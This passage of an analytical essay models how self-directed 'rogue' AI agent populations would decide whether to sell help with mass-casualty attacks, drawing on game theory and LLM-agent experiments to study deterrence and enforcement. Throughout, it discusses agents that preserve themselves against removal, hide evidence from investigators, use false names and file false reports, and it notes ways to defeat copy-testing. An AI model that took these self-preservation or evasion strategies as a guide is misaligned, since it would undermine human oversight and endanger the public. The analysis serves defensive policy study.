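Suppose each generation has a 5 percent chance of such a shock. Serving humans reduces an agent's growth factor by a tenth, humans restore only the agents that served, and no agent can repair itself. In a normal generation, a purely self-directed lineage doubles, while a lineage grows by a factor of 1.9 if half its agents serve and 1.8 if all of them do. After 20 normal generations, the average wait for a shock, the self-directed lineage has grown almost three times as much as the mixed one.

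The first shock then eliminates the self-directed lineage. The mixed lineage loses half its agents, and the lineage in which every agent serves loses none. Over the long run, the mixed lineage does best, because it grows almost as fast as the self-directed one in normal times and always has survivors. In Lo and Zhao's simulation of six types over 200 generations, the half-and-half type became the most common.

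This advantage depends on agents needing people. If shocks come in only 2 percent of generations, selection favours no service, however carefully humans choose, once a lineage's own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what humans can provide. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of assumptions at random from ranges they considered illustrative. Selection favoured some service to humans in only 7.9 percent of these, even though none of the lineages could repair themselves. They warn that such percentages aren't real-world probabilities.

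A rogue population would probably depend less on people than the lineages in this model do, since it would already be finding its own computing power. Customers might restart an agent that did useful work for them, but few people would knowingly restart one after a massacre. A self-directed agent is also not necessarily reckless, since even a wholly selfish one could turn down a mass-casualty client to protect itself. Still, as in the model, the lineage that is ahead in ordinary times may be the first to disappear in a crisis, and a client could meet it while it is still ahead.

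### Short-sighted evolution and evolutionary suicide

A trait can spread because it brings an immediate gain, even if it has no lasting advantage. In *Short-Sighted Evolution and the Virulence of Pathogenic Microorganisms*, Bruce Levin and James Bull (1994) called this short-sighted evolution and used it to explain why some microbes do so much damage to the people they infect. Poliovirus normally multiplies in the gut and spreads to other people from there. Viruses that invade the nervous system can multiply there too, and may paralyse the patient, but they rarely spread from there to anyone else. Selection inside one patient favours the invaders for a few days, although invading the nervous system does not help the virus spread between patients.

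The equivalent for rogue agents would be the period between crackdowns. Reckless lineages could multiply during that period, and a client seeking mass casualties needs to find only one of them before the next crackdown. Even if that crackdown eliminated them all, it would come too late to save the client's victims.

In the polio example, the virus as a whole survives because infections continue elsewhere. Evolutionary suicide is a more extreme case, in which a trait spreads through a population and destroys it. This can happen when individuals with the trait benefit from it but the whole population shares the damage.

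With one more assumption, the two-type model can produce a population that is destroyed as its reckless type spreads. Suppose the population has reached its limit of 10,000 agents and defenders remove 3 percent of reckless agents each generation, few enough that the reckless type keeps gaining. The added assumption is that each reckless agent has a one-in-a-million chance per generation of taking a contract that leads governments to eliminate every rogue agent. The chance of destruction each generation is then 0.01 percent with 100 reckless agents and 1 percent with 10,000, at which point the population would last about 100 generations on average. If the reckless type starts at 100 agents, there is a nearly 40 percent chance that the population is wiped out before reckless agents make up half of it.

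Selection does not stop reckless agents from taking contracts that most others refuse. The reckless type leaves more copies in every generation before the final crackdown. That crackdown destroys both types, so cautious agents gain nothing from their restraint. A crackdown that spared cautious agents would change the outcome, because the reckless type would then suffer the consequences of the damage it caused.

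One of Lo and Zhao's simulations comes close to this. Its AI lineages depend entirely on humans to restore them after shocks, but their growth harms humans. As the human population declines, it can restore fewer agents, each shock does more damage, and the AI population collapses. Throughout the decline, selection keeps the share of agents serving humans at 20 percent, although humans need 32 percent to keep growing as AI becomes more abundant. Humans then recover, the AI population grows again, and the cycle repeats.

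In nature, separate populations can limit the damage, because a restrained group may survive and spread into places where a reckless one has died out. Rogue agents that used the same networks and faced the same governments might not be separated in this way. Unlike viruses, they could foresee the danger, and a cautious agent that did so would have a reason to interfere with reckless agents as well as to refuse such contracts.

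## How shared punishment changes the decision

A government that can't find the rogue agent behind an attack might try to eliminate all of them. Let *c*, the general crackdown, be the probability that an attack provokes a campaign that eliminates rogue agents whether or not they took part. A seller then risks the crackdown as well as the targeted loss *q*. If nobody else would do the work, it accepts only if

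*B* > (*q* + *c*)*V*.

The agent with a *V* of 100 accepted a payment of 10 when *q* was 0.02. If *c* is 0.3, its expected loss rises from 2 to 32, so it refuses. The threat of a crackdown can therefore deter a seller that investigators would probably never identify.

In a population of 1,000 such agents, one agent's acceptance puts all of them at risk of the crackdown. Each loses an expected 30, for a total of 30,000, but a self-interested seller counts only its own 30. If the client raised the payment to 40, the seller would come out 8 ahead while the other 999 agents lost almost 30,000 in total. The nearly bankrupt agent, with a *V* of 10, would still accept the original payment.

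### When refusing no longer prevents the crackdown

An agent that refuses is still in danger if the client can go to another seller. Let *r* be the probability that some other agent accepts anyway. An agent that accepts faces elimination with probability *q* + *c*. An agent that refuses still faces *cr*, because another seller may bring about the same attack and the same crackdown. Accepting adds only the difference between the two, so the condition becomes

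*B* > [*q* + *c*(1 − *r*)]*V*.

With the same numbers as before, the expected loss from accepting is 17 when *r* is 0.5, and the agent refuses. When *r* is 0.9, the loss is only 5 and it accepts. It changes its mind at an *r* of about 0.73. In general, the threshold is

*r* = 1 − (*B*/*V* − *q*)/*c*.

Agents with more to lose have higher thresholds. If the client offers each of them 10, and *q* and *c* stay the same, the results are:

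| Survival value (*V*) | Expected loss if nobody else would accept | When the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.6 | always |
| 50 | 16 | when *r* is above 0.40 |
| 100 | 32 | when *r* is above 0.73 |
| 200 | 64 | when *r* is above 0.90 |
| 600 | 192 | never |

The agent with a *V* of 600 never accepts because its targeted loss alone is 12, regardless of what other agents do. If defenders raised *q* from 0.02 to 0.12, the agent with a *V* of 100 would also refuse, even if another agent were certain to accept. Raising *c* wouldn't have this effect, because *c* drops out of the condition when *r* is 1.

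Economists have found the same weakness in the punishment of people. In Becker's model, courts punish only the guilty. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023), a law review article on collective punishment, describes how Polinsky and Shavell added wrongful convictions to that model and concluded that these weaken deterrence, as wrongful acquittals do. A person who may be punished even if innocent has less to lose by committing the offence.

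### Simplifications in the formula

Adding *q* and *c* slightly overstates the danger, because an agent can be eliminated only once, but the difference hardly matters. If the two risks are independent, the combined probability in the example is 0.314 instead of 0.32.

A more important assumption is that all the sellers are considering the same attack, so that a refusal changes only who carries it out. If other agents are selling to other clients, refusing still prevents one attack. Suppose one other attack is certain to happen, and each attack has an independent 30 percent chance of provoking the crackdown. A second attack raises the overall chance from 30 to 51 percent. The agent's expected loss from accepting is then 23, so it refuses a payment of 10. With these numbers, it would accept only if it expected at least four other attacks. Agents are therefore most likely to abandon restraint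 when one client asks many sellers to carry out the same attack.

The formula also treats *r* as unaffected by the agent's own choice. This is reasonable for unrelated sellers but not for exact copies in the same situation. If the only other possible sellers are such copies, an agent that refuses can expect them to refuse too, because they will reason the same way. It should then set *r* close to zero, so the full expected loss of 32 applies.

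### How a belief in reckless sellers can create them

Agents would have to guess *r*, and their guesses can be self-fulfilling. Suppose every agent in a population has a *V* of 100. If each expects the others to refuse, each refuses because it would lose 32 for a payment of 10. If each expects another agent to accept, each accepts because it would lose only 2 for the same payment. Either expectation would prove correct with the same agents, client and payment. Varian found a similar pair of stable outcomes when people share responsibility for a system's reliability.

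In a mixed population, agents that would otherwise refuse contracts could start accepting them in stages. Suppose a rumour, true or false, convinces agents that there is an even chance of a desperate seller with a *V* of 30. Those with a *V* of 50 now accept. Other agents realise this and raise their estimate of *r* to 0.8, so those with a *V* of 100 accept too. The estimate then rises above 0.9, and those with a *V* of 200 also accept. A government that publicly warned of reckless agents everywhere might start the same process if cautious agents believed it.

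Growth in the population of sellers could also lead an agent to accept. If each of the other sellers has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting, *r* is 63 percent with 1,000 of them and 78 percent with 1,500. The agent with a *V* of 100 refuses at 1,000 and accepts at 1,500, switching at about 1,320. Only sellers the client can reach count toward these totals.

An agent that believes other sellers are reckless also has a lower *V*, because it expects them to provoke a crackdown that shortens its life. If it believed they doubled its daily chance of ending, the value of its future income would halve. For an agent with an initial *V* of 100, that would lower the threshold from 0.73 to 0.40.

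### Why governments might threaten everyone anyway

Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, compare punishing one suspect with punishing a whole group known to contain the offender. If there are ten suspects and no evidence, fining one of them 1,000 at random deters the offender as much as fining all ten 100 each, because the offender expects to lose 100 either way. If the authorities can spend money on detection, punishing individuals is always better for deterrence. Their model has only one potential offender, and including the possibility that somebody else commits the offence anyway would weaken the case for group punishment further.

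Governments might still choose a general crackdown on rogue agents for two reasons. First, they can't make up for poor detection by increasing the penalty for the few they catch, because they can't punish an agent more severely than by eliminating it. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* finds that enforcers turn to group punishment when the penalty is capped in this way. Second, they may see no harm in eliminating agents that did nothing wrong. In the article's model, enforcers who ignore harm to the innocent, and can punish for free, have no reason to spend anything on finding the offender.

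The limited experimental evidence gives little support to group punishment. In *Strike one hundred to educate one*, Chapkovski (2021) put people in groups of three and had them decide over 15 rounds how many of their 20 tokens to invest in a shared project. Each round, a computer had a one-in-three chance of checking whether anyone had invested 10 tokens or fewer. If someone had, only the low investors lost money in some groups, while everyone did in others. Punishing everyone was ineffective overall, and when members could also punish each other, they cooperated less under group punishment than under individual punishment.

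Chapkovski attributes these results to a sense of unfairness, since most participants judged collective punishment unfair. A purely self-interested agent wouldn't care about fairness, so the experiment may understate how well such threats would work on it. But Chapkovski also describes an unpublished experiment by Dickson in which one member of a five-person group could punish the others collectively. The threat helped only slightly and briefly when that member benefited from the group's cooperation, and it did harm when that member's interests were opposed to the group's. The relationship between governments and rogue agents would usually be closer to the second case.

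### Why cautious agents might police reckless ones

The shared loss that makes restraint fragile also gives cautious agents a reason for policing, which here means action by rogue agents to prevent, expose or punish dangerous contracts taken by other rogue agents. Suppose an agent with a *V* of 100 refuses a contract but thinks there is an even chance that another agent will accept it. Its expected loss is still 15, so it should be willing to give up as much as 15 to make sure that no one accepts.

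Policing wouldn't have to be very effective to stop the unravelling. If it raised a seller's chance of elimination by more than 8 percentage points, *q* would be above 0.1, and an agent with a *V* of 100 would refuse a payment of 10 whatever it believed about the others. But a nearly bankrupt agent would still accept, so policing would have to stop its contracts before it finished the work.

As with reporting a client, each agent would prefer to leave policing to others. If stopping a contract costs 20, an agent that expects to lose only 15 from the contract won't stop it, even though doing so would save 1,000 agents 15,000 in total. A lineage of 50 copies that cares about all of them would stop it, because their combined expected loss is 750. Large lineages whose copies look after each other are therefore the most likely to police contracts. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* cites a model of tribal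 societies by Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci in which people do less to prevent crime as the group grows larger and richer, partly because they leave the work to others.

Authorities use collective punishment to create this motive. Levinson (2003) argued in *Collective sanctions* that authorities may punish a group's members because those members are well placed to identify, monitor and control whoever is responsible, even if nobody thinks they share the blame. Miceli and Segerson describe an old English law that required the residents of a village where a robbery took place to pursue the robber, and to compensate the victim if they failed to find him. The villagers probably knew their neighbours and noticed strangers, but unrelated rogue agents might not know who had taken a contract or which other agents existed.

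### Fearon and Laitin's in-group policing

The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin (1996) studied how members of different ethnic groups cooperate even though any individual could cheat a stranger. In their model, fear of retaliation can keep the peace in two ways. In a "spiral" equilibrium, individuals behave because everyone expects a dispute between two people to spread quickly to both groups. Under in-group policing, the victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the offender's own group to identify and punish him. Each arrangement is stable as long as people expect it to continue, and Fearon and Laitin found historical examples that seemed to fit both.

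A general crackdown resembles the spiral, because governments retaliate against all rogue agents for what one did. In-group policing is more attractive because it punishes the offender and so doesn't depend on *r*. It also tolerates accidents better, since one reckless individual needn't set the two groups against each other.

The comparison fails in several ways. Neighbouring groups gain from dealing with each other, so both have a reason to keep the peace, but a government may see no benefit in having rogue agents around. A group can overlook the cheating of one of its traders if it trusts the offender's group to punish him, but no government could overlook a massacre because other agents promised to punish the seller. In-group policing would have to prevent almost all such contracts, and no one would trust it unless agents had first practised it on smaller offences.

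The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn (1988) modelled groups whose members are all punished when one breaks a rule. He found that such a group could rationally regulate its members, do nothing or revolt against the authority. The best response depends partly on the group's size and cohesion. Collective sanctions are stable only if compliance is clearly better than the best alternative.

For rogue agents, a revolt could mean working together to resist removal or protecting a reckless seller after an attack. If investigators don't yet know that a rogue agent was involved, exposing the seller could trigger the crackdown that cautious agents fear, so cautious agents might help hide the evidence. Peer pressure can therefore harm the public as well as protect it. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* reports computer simulations in which peer pressure often reinforced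 official incentives but sometimes worked against them. The outcome depended on how large the incentives were, how much group members had to compete for them, and how strongly members influenced each other.

### What defenders would have to do

Policing pays much better if defenders spare the lineages that do it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that some agent will accept a contract, and one lineage can reduce this to 45 percent at a cost of 5 for each of its copies. Each copy has a *V* of 100, and the crackdown normally has a probability of 0.3. For a lineage they recognise as policing, defenders might cut that probability to 0.05. The expected loss per copy depends on what they do:

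| What defenders do | Loss without policing | Loss with policing | Gain before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all lineages alike | 15 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Recognise and mostly spare those that police | 15 | 2.3 | 12.7 |
| Mistake each kind for the other half the time | 8.8 | 7.9 | 0.9 |

Policing is worthwhile only in the second row. In the third row, defenders are just as willing to show mercy, but they show it to idle lineages as often as to active ones.

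Defenders would find it hard to tell whether a lineage was policing willing sellers, because when policing works, nothing happens, and they would see the same thing if nobody had tried to buy help. A lineage could report a willing seller, but Miceli and Segerson point out that a threatened group has a reason to hand over somebody, guilty or not. A rogue lineage might accuse a competitor, for instance, so defenders would need independent evidence against the accused.

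They would also have to keep their promise after an attack. Miceli and Segerson note that deterrence requires the authorities to commit to a punishment policy in advance. A government might sincerely intend to spare cooperative lineages, then find this impossible with thousands of people dead and the public demanding action. The officials and analysts in RAND's exercise leaned towards more aggressive measures when they feared further attacks. If agents expect the government to break its promise, they have no reason to put resources into policing in the meantime.

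Many governments would probably want to remove every rogue agent anyway, because some would live by fraud or on stolen computing power, and even the honest ones would be beyond anyone's control. Policing one another could then only delay the agents' removal. If an agent makes a profit of $500 a day and expects defenders to eliminate it in 200 days, preventing an attack that would shorten this to 20 days is worth $90,000 to it. This might be enough to justify some policing, especially if the agent hoped to become harder to remove in the meantime. Defenders might not welcome policing that prevents attacks but lets rogue agents survive longer.

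A promise of total removal could also make agents more reckless. If it reduced an agent's *V* from 100 to 20, the expected loss from accepting would fall from 32 to 6.4, and the agent would take the payment of 10 even if no other seller existed. Defenders could avoid this without offering an amnesty by first going after the agents that take the worst contracts, and making that order credible. An agent would then gain time by refusing, even if it were eventually removed.

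### The view that antisocial strategies usually fail

Some optimists about AI expect self-interested agents to learn restraint much as people did. In their view, most people don't look for ways to cheat and hurt others, since doing so rarely benefits them. Societies have learned through trial and error to punish such behavior, and they change the rules when a form of cheating starts to work. The optimists expect capable AI systems to follow similar rules for similar reasons and, for example, to avoid starting a pandemic while humans can still retaliate.

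This account is reasonable for ordinary trade, where an agent that cheats its customers may lose them and can learn from the loss. But it relies on property rights, enforceable contracts, financial institutions, and mostly honest courts and police. An agent without an owner might have no legal standing to use any of these. It couldn't sue another agent for endangering it, and going to the police would reveal its existence.

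Critics add that human institutions work because nearly everyone values following norms for its own sake. If 1 percent of people don't, the other 99 percent will disapprove of them and punish them, even when doing so hurts the punishers somewhat. In a population of purely self-interested agents, someone would also have to watch the enforcers, since any of them might take a bribe from the seller. But rogue agents might not be purely self-interested. They would have learned from human writing and might keep some of their training, and one of the OpenAI agents gave up a plan to deceive a real person when another agent objected.

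Even if the optimists are right about most agents, trial and error is a poor way to learn about contracts this rare. An agent may only ever receive one such offer, and it could learn from the result that accepting was a mistake only after the attack had happened.

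## Whether agents could enforce a ban without a government

A crackdown could destroy cautious agents along with reckless ones, so the cautious agents have a motive to police the reckless ones. To do so, they would have to agree on what to ban, notice a banned deal, work out which agent was selling, and punish it before it delivered anything. Some of them would have to take on the burden of enforcement. If they failed at any of these steps, the deal would go through.

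### How good enforcement would have to be

Suppose twenty agents are willing to take a contract, and enforcers stop each of them with probability *s*, independently of the others. A client who tries one after another gets help unless enforcers stop all twenty, so the chance that at least one seller gets through is

1 − *s*²⁰.

The chance is 88 percent when *s* is 0.9 and 18 percent when *s* is 0.99. To lower it to 5 percent, enforcers could miss only about one deal in 390. If the population grew to include 200 willing sellers, the chance would be 87 percent even with *s* at 0.99.

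Enforcers have to succeed at several steps for *s* to be high. If they notice 90 percent of deals, identify the seller in 90 percent of those and act in time in 90 percent of those, *s* is only 0.73, and a client with twenty sellers to try is almost certain to succeed. For *s* to reach 0.99, each of the three steps would have to work about 99.7 percent of the time.

These figures assume that all twenty agents stay willing however dangerous the contract becomes, which makes enforcement look less effective than it is. An agent with a *V* of 100 that expected enforcers to eliminate it nine times out of ten would have an expected loss of 90, so it would refuse a payment of 10. The nearly bankrupt agent with a *V* of 10 would still accept, because its expected loss is 9. If the threat left two of the twenty sellers willing, the client's chance at an *s* of 0.9 would fall from 88 to 19 percent.

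Enforcers could also target the client. Suppose stopping a deal exposes the client half the time, and exposure ends the search. The client then succeeds with probability 0.1/(1 − 0.45), or about 18 percent. Exposing the client half the time lowers the client's chance of success about as much as raising *s* from 0.9 to 0.99 would, and is probably much easier.

### Agreeing on a ban and noticing a breach

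Most rogue agents might agree that nobody should sell help with a massacre, but they would find it harder to agree on which jobs count, because a client can lie about what the work is for. A ban broad enough to catch disguised contracts would also cost honest sellers income, which the poorest agents could least afford to lose.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) provides some evidence on how language-model agents form shared standards. The researchers had twelve agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a pot shared with three others. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token an agent contributed returned only 0.4 to that agent but 1.6 to the group. They then asked every agent privately what contribution was typical and what was acceptable.

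The agents' answers converged more on what others typically contributed than on what was acceptable to contribute. In the version where agents could talk and influence who played with whom, the standard deviation of their answers fell from about 1 token to 0.13 for the typical contribution and 0.37 for the acceptable one. These agents only had to agree on a number between 0 and 10, whereas a ban on dangerous work would require them to judge many different jobs.

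They could also see what everyone in their group had contributed. A third agent might see no sign of a contract between a client and a seller until the attack. Agents could demand to inspect each other's records, but records that showed an agent wasn't selling would also show where it ran and who its customers were. Any investigator who had joined the scheme could also read these records.

The agents that refuse are better placed to notice that a client is looking for a willing agent. If one agent in a thousand is willing, hundreds will usually have refused the client before it finds one that accepts. Those that refused know that somebody is trying to buy, but not which agent finally accepted, which is another reason to concentrate on the client.

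### Sellers with many names

Suppose enforcers do learn that a seller called Heron took a banned contract. Expelling Heron achieves little if the same agent also trades under the name Magpie.

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed how hard this is to prevent. The paper is about peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work without anyone in charge. Douceur called it a Sybil attack when one participant poses as many. Without a trusted central authority to certify identities, two participants can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one alone could not. For example, a member could give every newcomer a computing puzzle and a short time limit to solve it.

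Douceur proved that such tests have severe limits. A participant with ten times the computing power of the weakest member can pass as ten members. If members test newcomers at different times, one participant can take the tests one after another and acquire any number of identities. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If admission requires *k* members to vouch, *k* colluding participants can admit any number of invented members. If honest members don't coordinate their tests, even a participant with minimal resources can obtain 100 identities in a group with 1,000 honest members where ten must vouch for each newcomer.

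To rule out these tricks, all participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone at the same time, and each identity would need more participants to vouch for it than there are cheats. Douceur thought these conditions unrealistic for any large system. Rogue agents would be especially unlikely to meet them, since some would have a week of computing left and others whole clusters of machines.

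Invented identities could defeat a ban in other ways too. A reckless agent could use ten names to outvote the others on what to ban, vouch for its own honesty, or accuse an innocent competitor. Even without deception, it is unclear whether a lineage of 50 copies should have one vote or 50. If every copy has a vote, the lineage that copies itself fastest controls the rules.

An agent can also drop a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, call this whitewashing and note that schemes based on reward and punishment are vulnerable to it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed the usual defence, which is to treat newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues", so that an agent that misbehaves and starts again goes through the same treatment again. This can preserve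 a good deal of cooperation, but it also penalises honest newcomers, and Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better when names are easy to replace.

For a large contract, the dues would have to be very high. Suppose the payment is $100,000 and the seller has an even chance of expulsion, after which it can start again under a new name. The contract is still worth taking unless starting again costs more than $200,000. An agent that clears $500 a day would need 400 days to earn that much, and one that clears $5 a day would need about 110 years. Dues that high would shut poor newcomers out of the market, and agents that can't earn an ordinary living are the most likely to accept a terrible offer.

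Taking a new name doesn't help an agent if enforcers destroy the copy itself. But they first have to find and take control of the machine it runs on, which is much harder than striking a name off a list.

### Why agents might leave punishment to others

Punishment burdens the punisher and benefits everyone else, so each agent would prefer that another do it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem with two simulated games in his 1986 paper *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*.

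In the norms game, 20 agents get repeated chances to cheat. An agent that cheats gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees the cheating can punish it, in which case the cheat loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. An agent deciding whether to cheat knows how likely each of the others is to see it. It cheats if that probability is below its "boldness", and its "vengefulness" is the probability that it punishes cheating it sees. After every four rounds, the highest scorers each leave two offspring, the lowest scorers leave none, and a few offspring mutate.

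Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations, with mixed results, and concluded that the norm against cheating would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, repeated it 1,000 times for up to a million generations and confirmed that the norm almost always collapses. Enforcement benefits everyone but hurts the vengeful agents who carry it out, so they leave fewer offspring. As vengefulness disappears, bolder agents do better.

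Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. In the second game, if an agent sees cheating and ignores it, any agent that notices can punish that agent. The punished agent loses 9 points, and the punisher again loses 2. The norm against cheating held in all five of Axelrod's runs. Galan and Izquierdo found that it still held after 100 generations in almost all their runs, but that in the long run it usually collapsed in this game too.

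The collapse happens because leniency is rarely noticed. When every agent is fully vengeful, an agent gains from cheating only if each of the others has less than about a 2 percent chance of seeing it. The few violations that remain are therefore nearly invisible, and so is the failure to punish them. Lenient agents avoid the points they would lose by punishing and are almost never punished themselves, so leniency spreads. There may also be long periods without cheating, when vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's score and can drift downwards by chance. When somebody finally cheats, too few agents may be left who would punish it.

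Galan and Izquierdo found that the norm did better when they raised the reward for cheating from 3 points to 10. It survived in almost all runs, because there was enough cheating to expose agents that didn't punish it. When they instead cut the punishment for not punishing cheaters to a tenth, which they considered more realistic, the norm quickly collapsed.

Contracts for mass killing would be rare and secret, which is about the worst combination for a metanorm. Rogue agents might do better if they also banned more common offences, such as cheating other agents, because that would keep them in the habit of punishing. Galan and Izquierdo add that metanorms probably need a strong link between an agent's willingness to punish cheats and its willingness to punish bystanders. Otherwise, agents could obey the norm and leave enforcement to others. *The evolution of metanorms*, another replication,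 disputes the need for such a link and generally supports Axelrod's results. Axelrod's short runs are also relevant, because if a generation of rogue agents took a week, 100 generations would last nearly two years, and a norm that held that long would be worth having.

### Punishing together

In Axelrod's games, each agent decides alone whether to punish. But people usually talk first, and punish an offender together only if enough of them are willing. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models this behavior.

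Individuals meet in groups of 18, and those willing to punish begin by sending a signal that reduces their own payoff. If enough others signal too, they cooperate and punish anyone who doesn't. Otherwise they neither cooperate nor punish, and lose only what they spent on the signal. Each punisher also loses less when more take part. If one punisher acting alone would lose *k*, each of *n* punishers loses *k*/*n*². Four punishers therefore lose a sixteenth of *k* each, and a quarter of *k* in total.

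A willing minority can then sustain cooperation. Four punishers in a group of 18 secure about two thirds of the maximum gains possible in the model. Individuals who cooperate but never punish don't drive the punishers out, because if punishers became too rare, some groups would have too few to sustain cooperation and would lose those gains.

However, a population with no punishers is usually also stable, because a lone punisher spends effort on signals that nobody answers. A few punishers could spread only if group members were slightly related, the threshold was low and cooperation was valuable enough. With a relatedness of 0.07, roughly that of human foraging bands, they could spread when the benefits of cooperation were four times what cooperators gave up, but not when they were twice as much. Copies in one lineage are far more alike than members of a foraging band, so a large lineage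 might start enforcing a ban more easily than unrelated people could.

The model's standard for success is still much too weak for a ban on mass-casualty contracts. Boyd and colleagues assume that 10 percent of individuals fail to cooperate in any period, by mistake or because cooperating is too great a burden for them, even when they expect punishment. In a group of 18, at least one member then defects in 85 percent of periods. Hunters who share food can live well with that failure rate because they still benefit from what the others contribute.

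Offenders may also fight back, which is enough to stop this kind of punishment from spreading, according to *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014). A reckless rogue agent could retaliate by telling investigators where the enforcers are running.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens when agents can report one another. They simulated three competitive settings: marketing products on social media, running rival chatbot services, and fishing in a shared lake. Each setting had rules based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive claims. The researchers used four methods to make half the agents "bad". One was to fine-tune them on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings. The other three were prompts, which ranged from telling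 agents to win at all costs to telling them outright to abuse the reporting system. Under the simplest reporting rule, a single report removed the accused agent for the rest of the 15 rounds.

The fine-tuned bad agents used false reports to get rid of competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. In the marketing and chatbot settings, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, though, the fine-tuned bad agents mostly reported real overfishing, because a competitor that took too many fish reduced everyone's catch. This is the best experimental support so far for the idea that agents without scruples would police a shared danger. But when the researchers told agents to win at all costs instead of fine-tuning them, false reports became so common in the fishing setting that most agents were gone within three rounds.

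Ye and Steinhardt then tried better rules. They scored each by how well it removed bad agents while sparing good ones, with 1 meaning no better than removing agents at random. Against the fine-tuned bad agents, the scores were:

| What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Have a small AI model check the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
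| Also remove the reporter if the check fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Give more weight to reporters with good records | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The last rule was the most dependable, coming first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. It gives each reporter a reputation of

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *kF*),

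where *v* is the number of reports that passed the check, *k* sets how severe the penalty is, and *F* counts the first false report once, the second twice, the third three times and so on. A newcomer starts at 0.67. With *k* at 3, an agent that files three false reports and no true ones falls to about 0.10, and others can largely ignore it.

A rogue population would have trouble copying this system. Someone has to run the checks, keep the records and carry out the removals, and the platform did all three in the experiment. In a rogue population, an agent with a reputation of 0.10 could also return to 0.67 by taking a new name. The simulated agents couldn't change names or hide their actions from the platform.

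Agents may also be reluctant to pay for enforcement. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models played a public goods game in which they could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Each member of that group received 20 extra tokens and could spend one to take three from another member. The main finding was that models trained to reason at length before answering tend to free-ride. This is a bad sign, because rogue agents capable enough to earn a living would probably reason in this way. However, the models are now more than a year old, and the stakes were only tokens.

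Muralidharan and colleagues tested a milder sanction, in which agents rated one another and those with poor ratings were less likely to be chosen for a group. The ratings identified agents that contributed less than their groupmates, but had little effect on what those agents did next. Group discussion corrected their behaviour further, by almost six times as much as the ratings had. Fewer than 1 percent of agents were excluded entirely. Discussion made behaviour more uniform but did not reliably raise contributions, and in some comparisons it lowered them. When the researchers disrupted the groups, agents' expectations recovered faster than their behaviour. All four models in the main experiment were small and old, so these numbers may not hold for current models.

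### The best case for enforcement

Enforcement looks more feasible if sellers depend on a marketplace. Its operator could act as the central authority that Douceur's systems lacked, by certifying names, demanding deposits and keeping records. The operator would lose very little by excluding a seller, who could lose most of its customers. The operator would also have a strong motive to enforce a ban, since governments would go after the marketplace first. Some human criminal forums have banned certain kinds of business.

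A marketplace operator could help by refusing to carry the client's advertisement, without identifying or punishing any seller. This may be the most useful thing a private ban could do. If the refusal cuts the client's reach from 1,000 independent sellers to 50, the chance that at least one accepts falls from 63 percent to about 5 percent, as in the earlier example. However, the client may have been able to reach 1,000 sellers only because of the marketplace. A ban there would also do little if a rival marketplace accepted the advertisement.

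Reputation could work on a smaller scale without an operator. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes indirect reciprocity as a way to uphold norms without requiring agents to punish others at a loss to themselves. Agents that refuse to trade with a member in bad standing may lose a little business, but they don't have to attack anyone. This could deter an agent that expects to trade for years, but it would hardly affect one that is about to run out of money.

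Agents could also report the client to human authorities, who would then pay for the investigation and arrest. The report needn't identify the seller, and the client is a person or group with a body and an address, so new online names offer the client less protection. Ye and Steinhardt's results suggest that police would receive many false reports, but they could look for independent evidence. Of all these methods, reporting the client requires the least from rogue agents, but it depends on a government to enforce the ban.

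A dominant lineage might pay for enforcement by itself, since large lineages have the most to lose from a crackdown. If it had 600 of 1,000 rogue agents, and each copy stood to lose an expected 15 as before, its total expected loss would be 9,000, so it would gain by spending 5,000 on a system that reliably prevented such contracts. It could also lend money to agents close to bankruptcy, which would remove their reason to accept the contracts, though other agents might then pretend to be poor.

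But even this lineage would have to detect deals made by 400 agents it doesn't control. As the main enforcer, it would also have to watch its own copies, because a flaw they shared could make it the main supplier. People might find such a lineage more worrying than the sellers it suppressed.

Finally, software agents can check each other in a way people can't. One agent could run an exact copy of another, make it the terrible offer thousands of times, and count the acceptances. If 300 trials all end in refusal, the true rate of acceptance could still be about 1 percent. If 3,000 trials do, the rate is probably below one in a thousand. Agents could refuse to do business with anyone who wouldn't take this test.

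Such a test would have to include the agent's notes and remaining funds, because both can change its decision. The copy must also not realise that the offer is fake. The tester needs to know that it has received the same agent that takes the jobs. A digital fingerprint can show that two files are identical, but an agent could hand over one file and run another. Special hardware can authenticate a machine, but Douceur pointed out that these schemes implicitly rely on whoever issued the keys, which is again a trusted central authority. The method would therefore work best within one lineage that controls its own machines, and worst with strangers that have something to hide.

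### Ostrom's conditions for self-government

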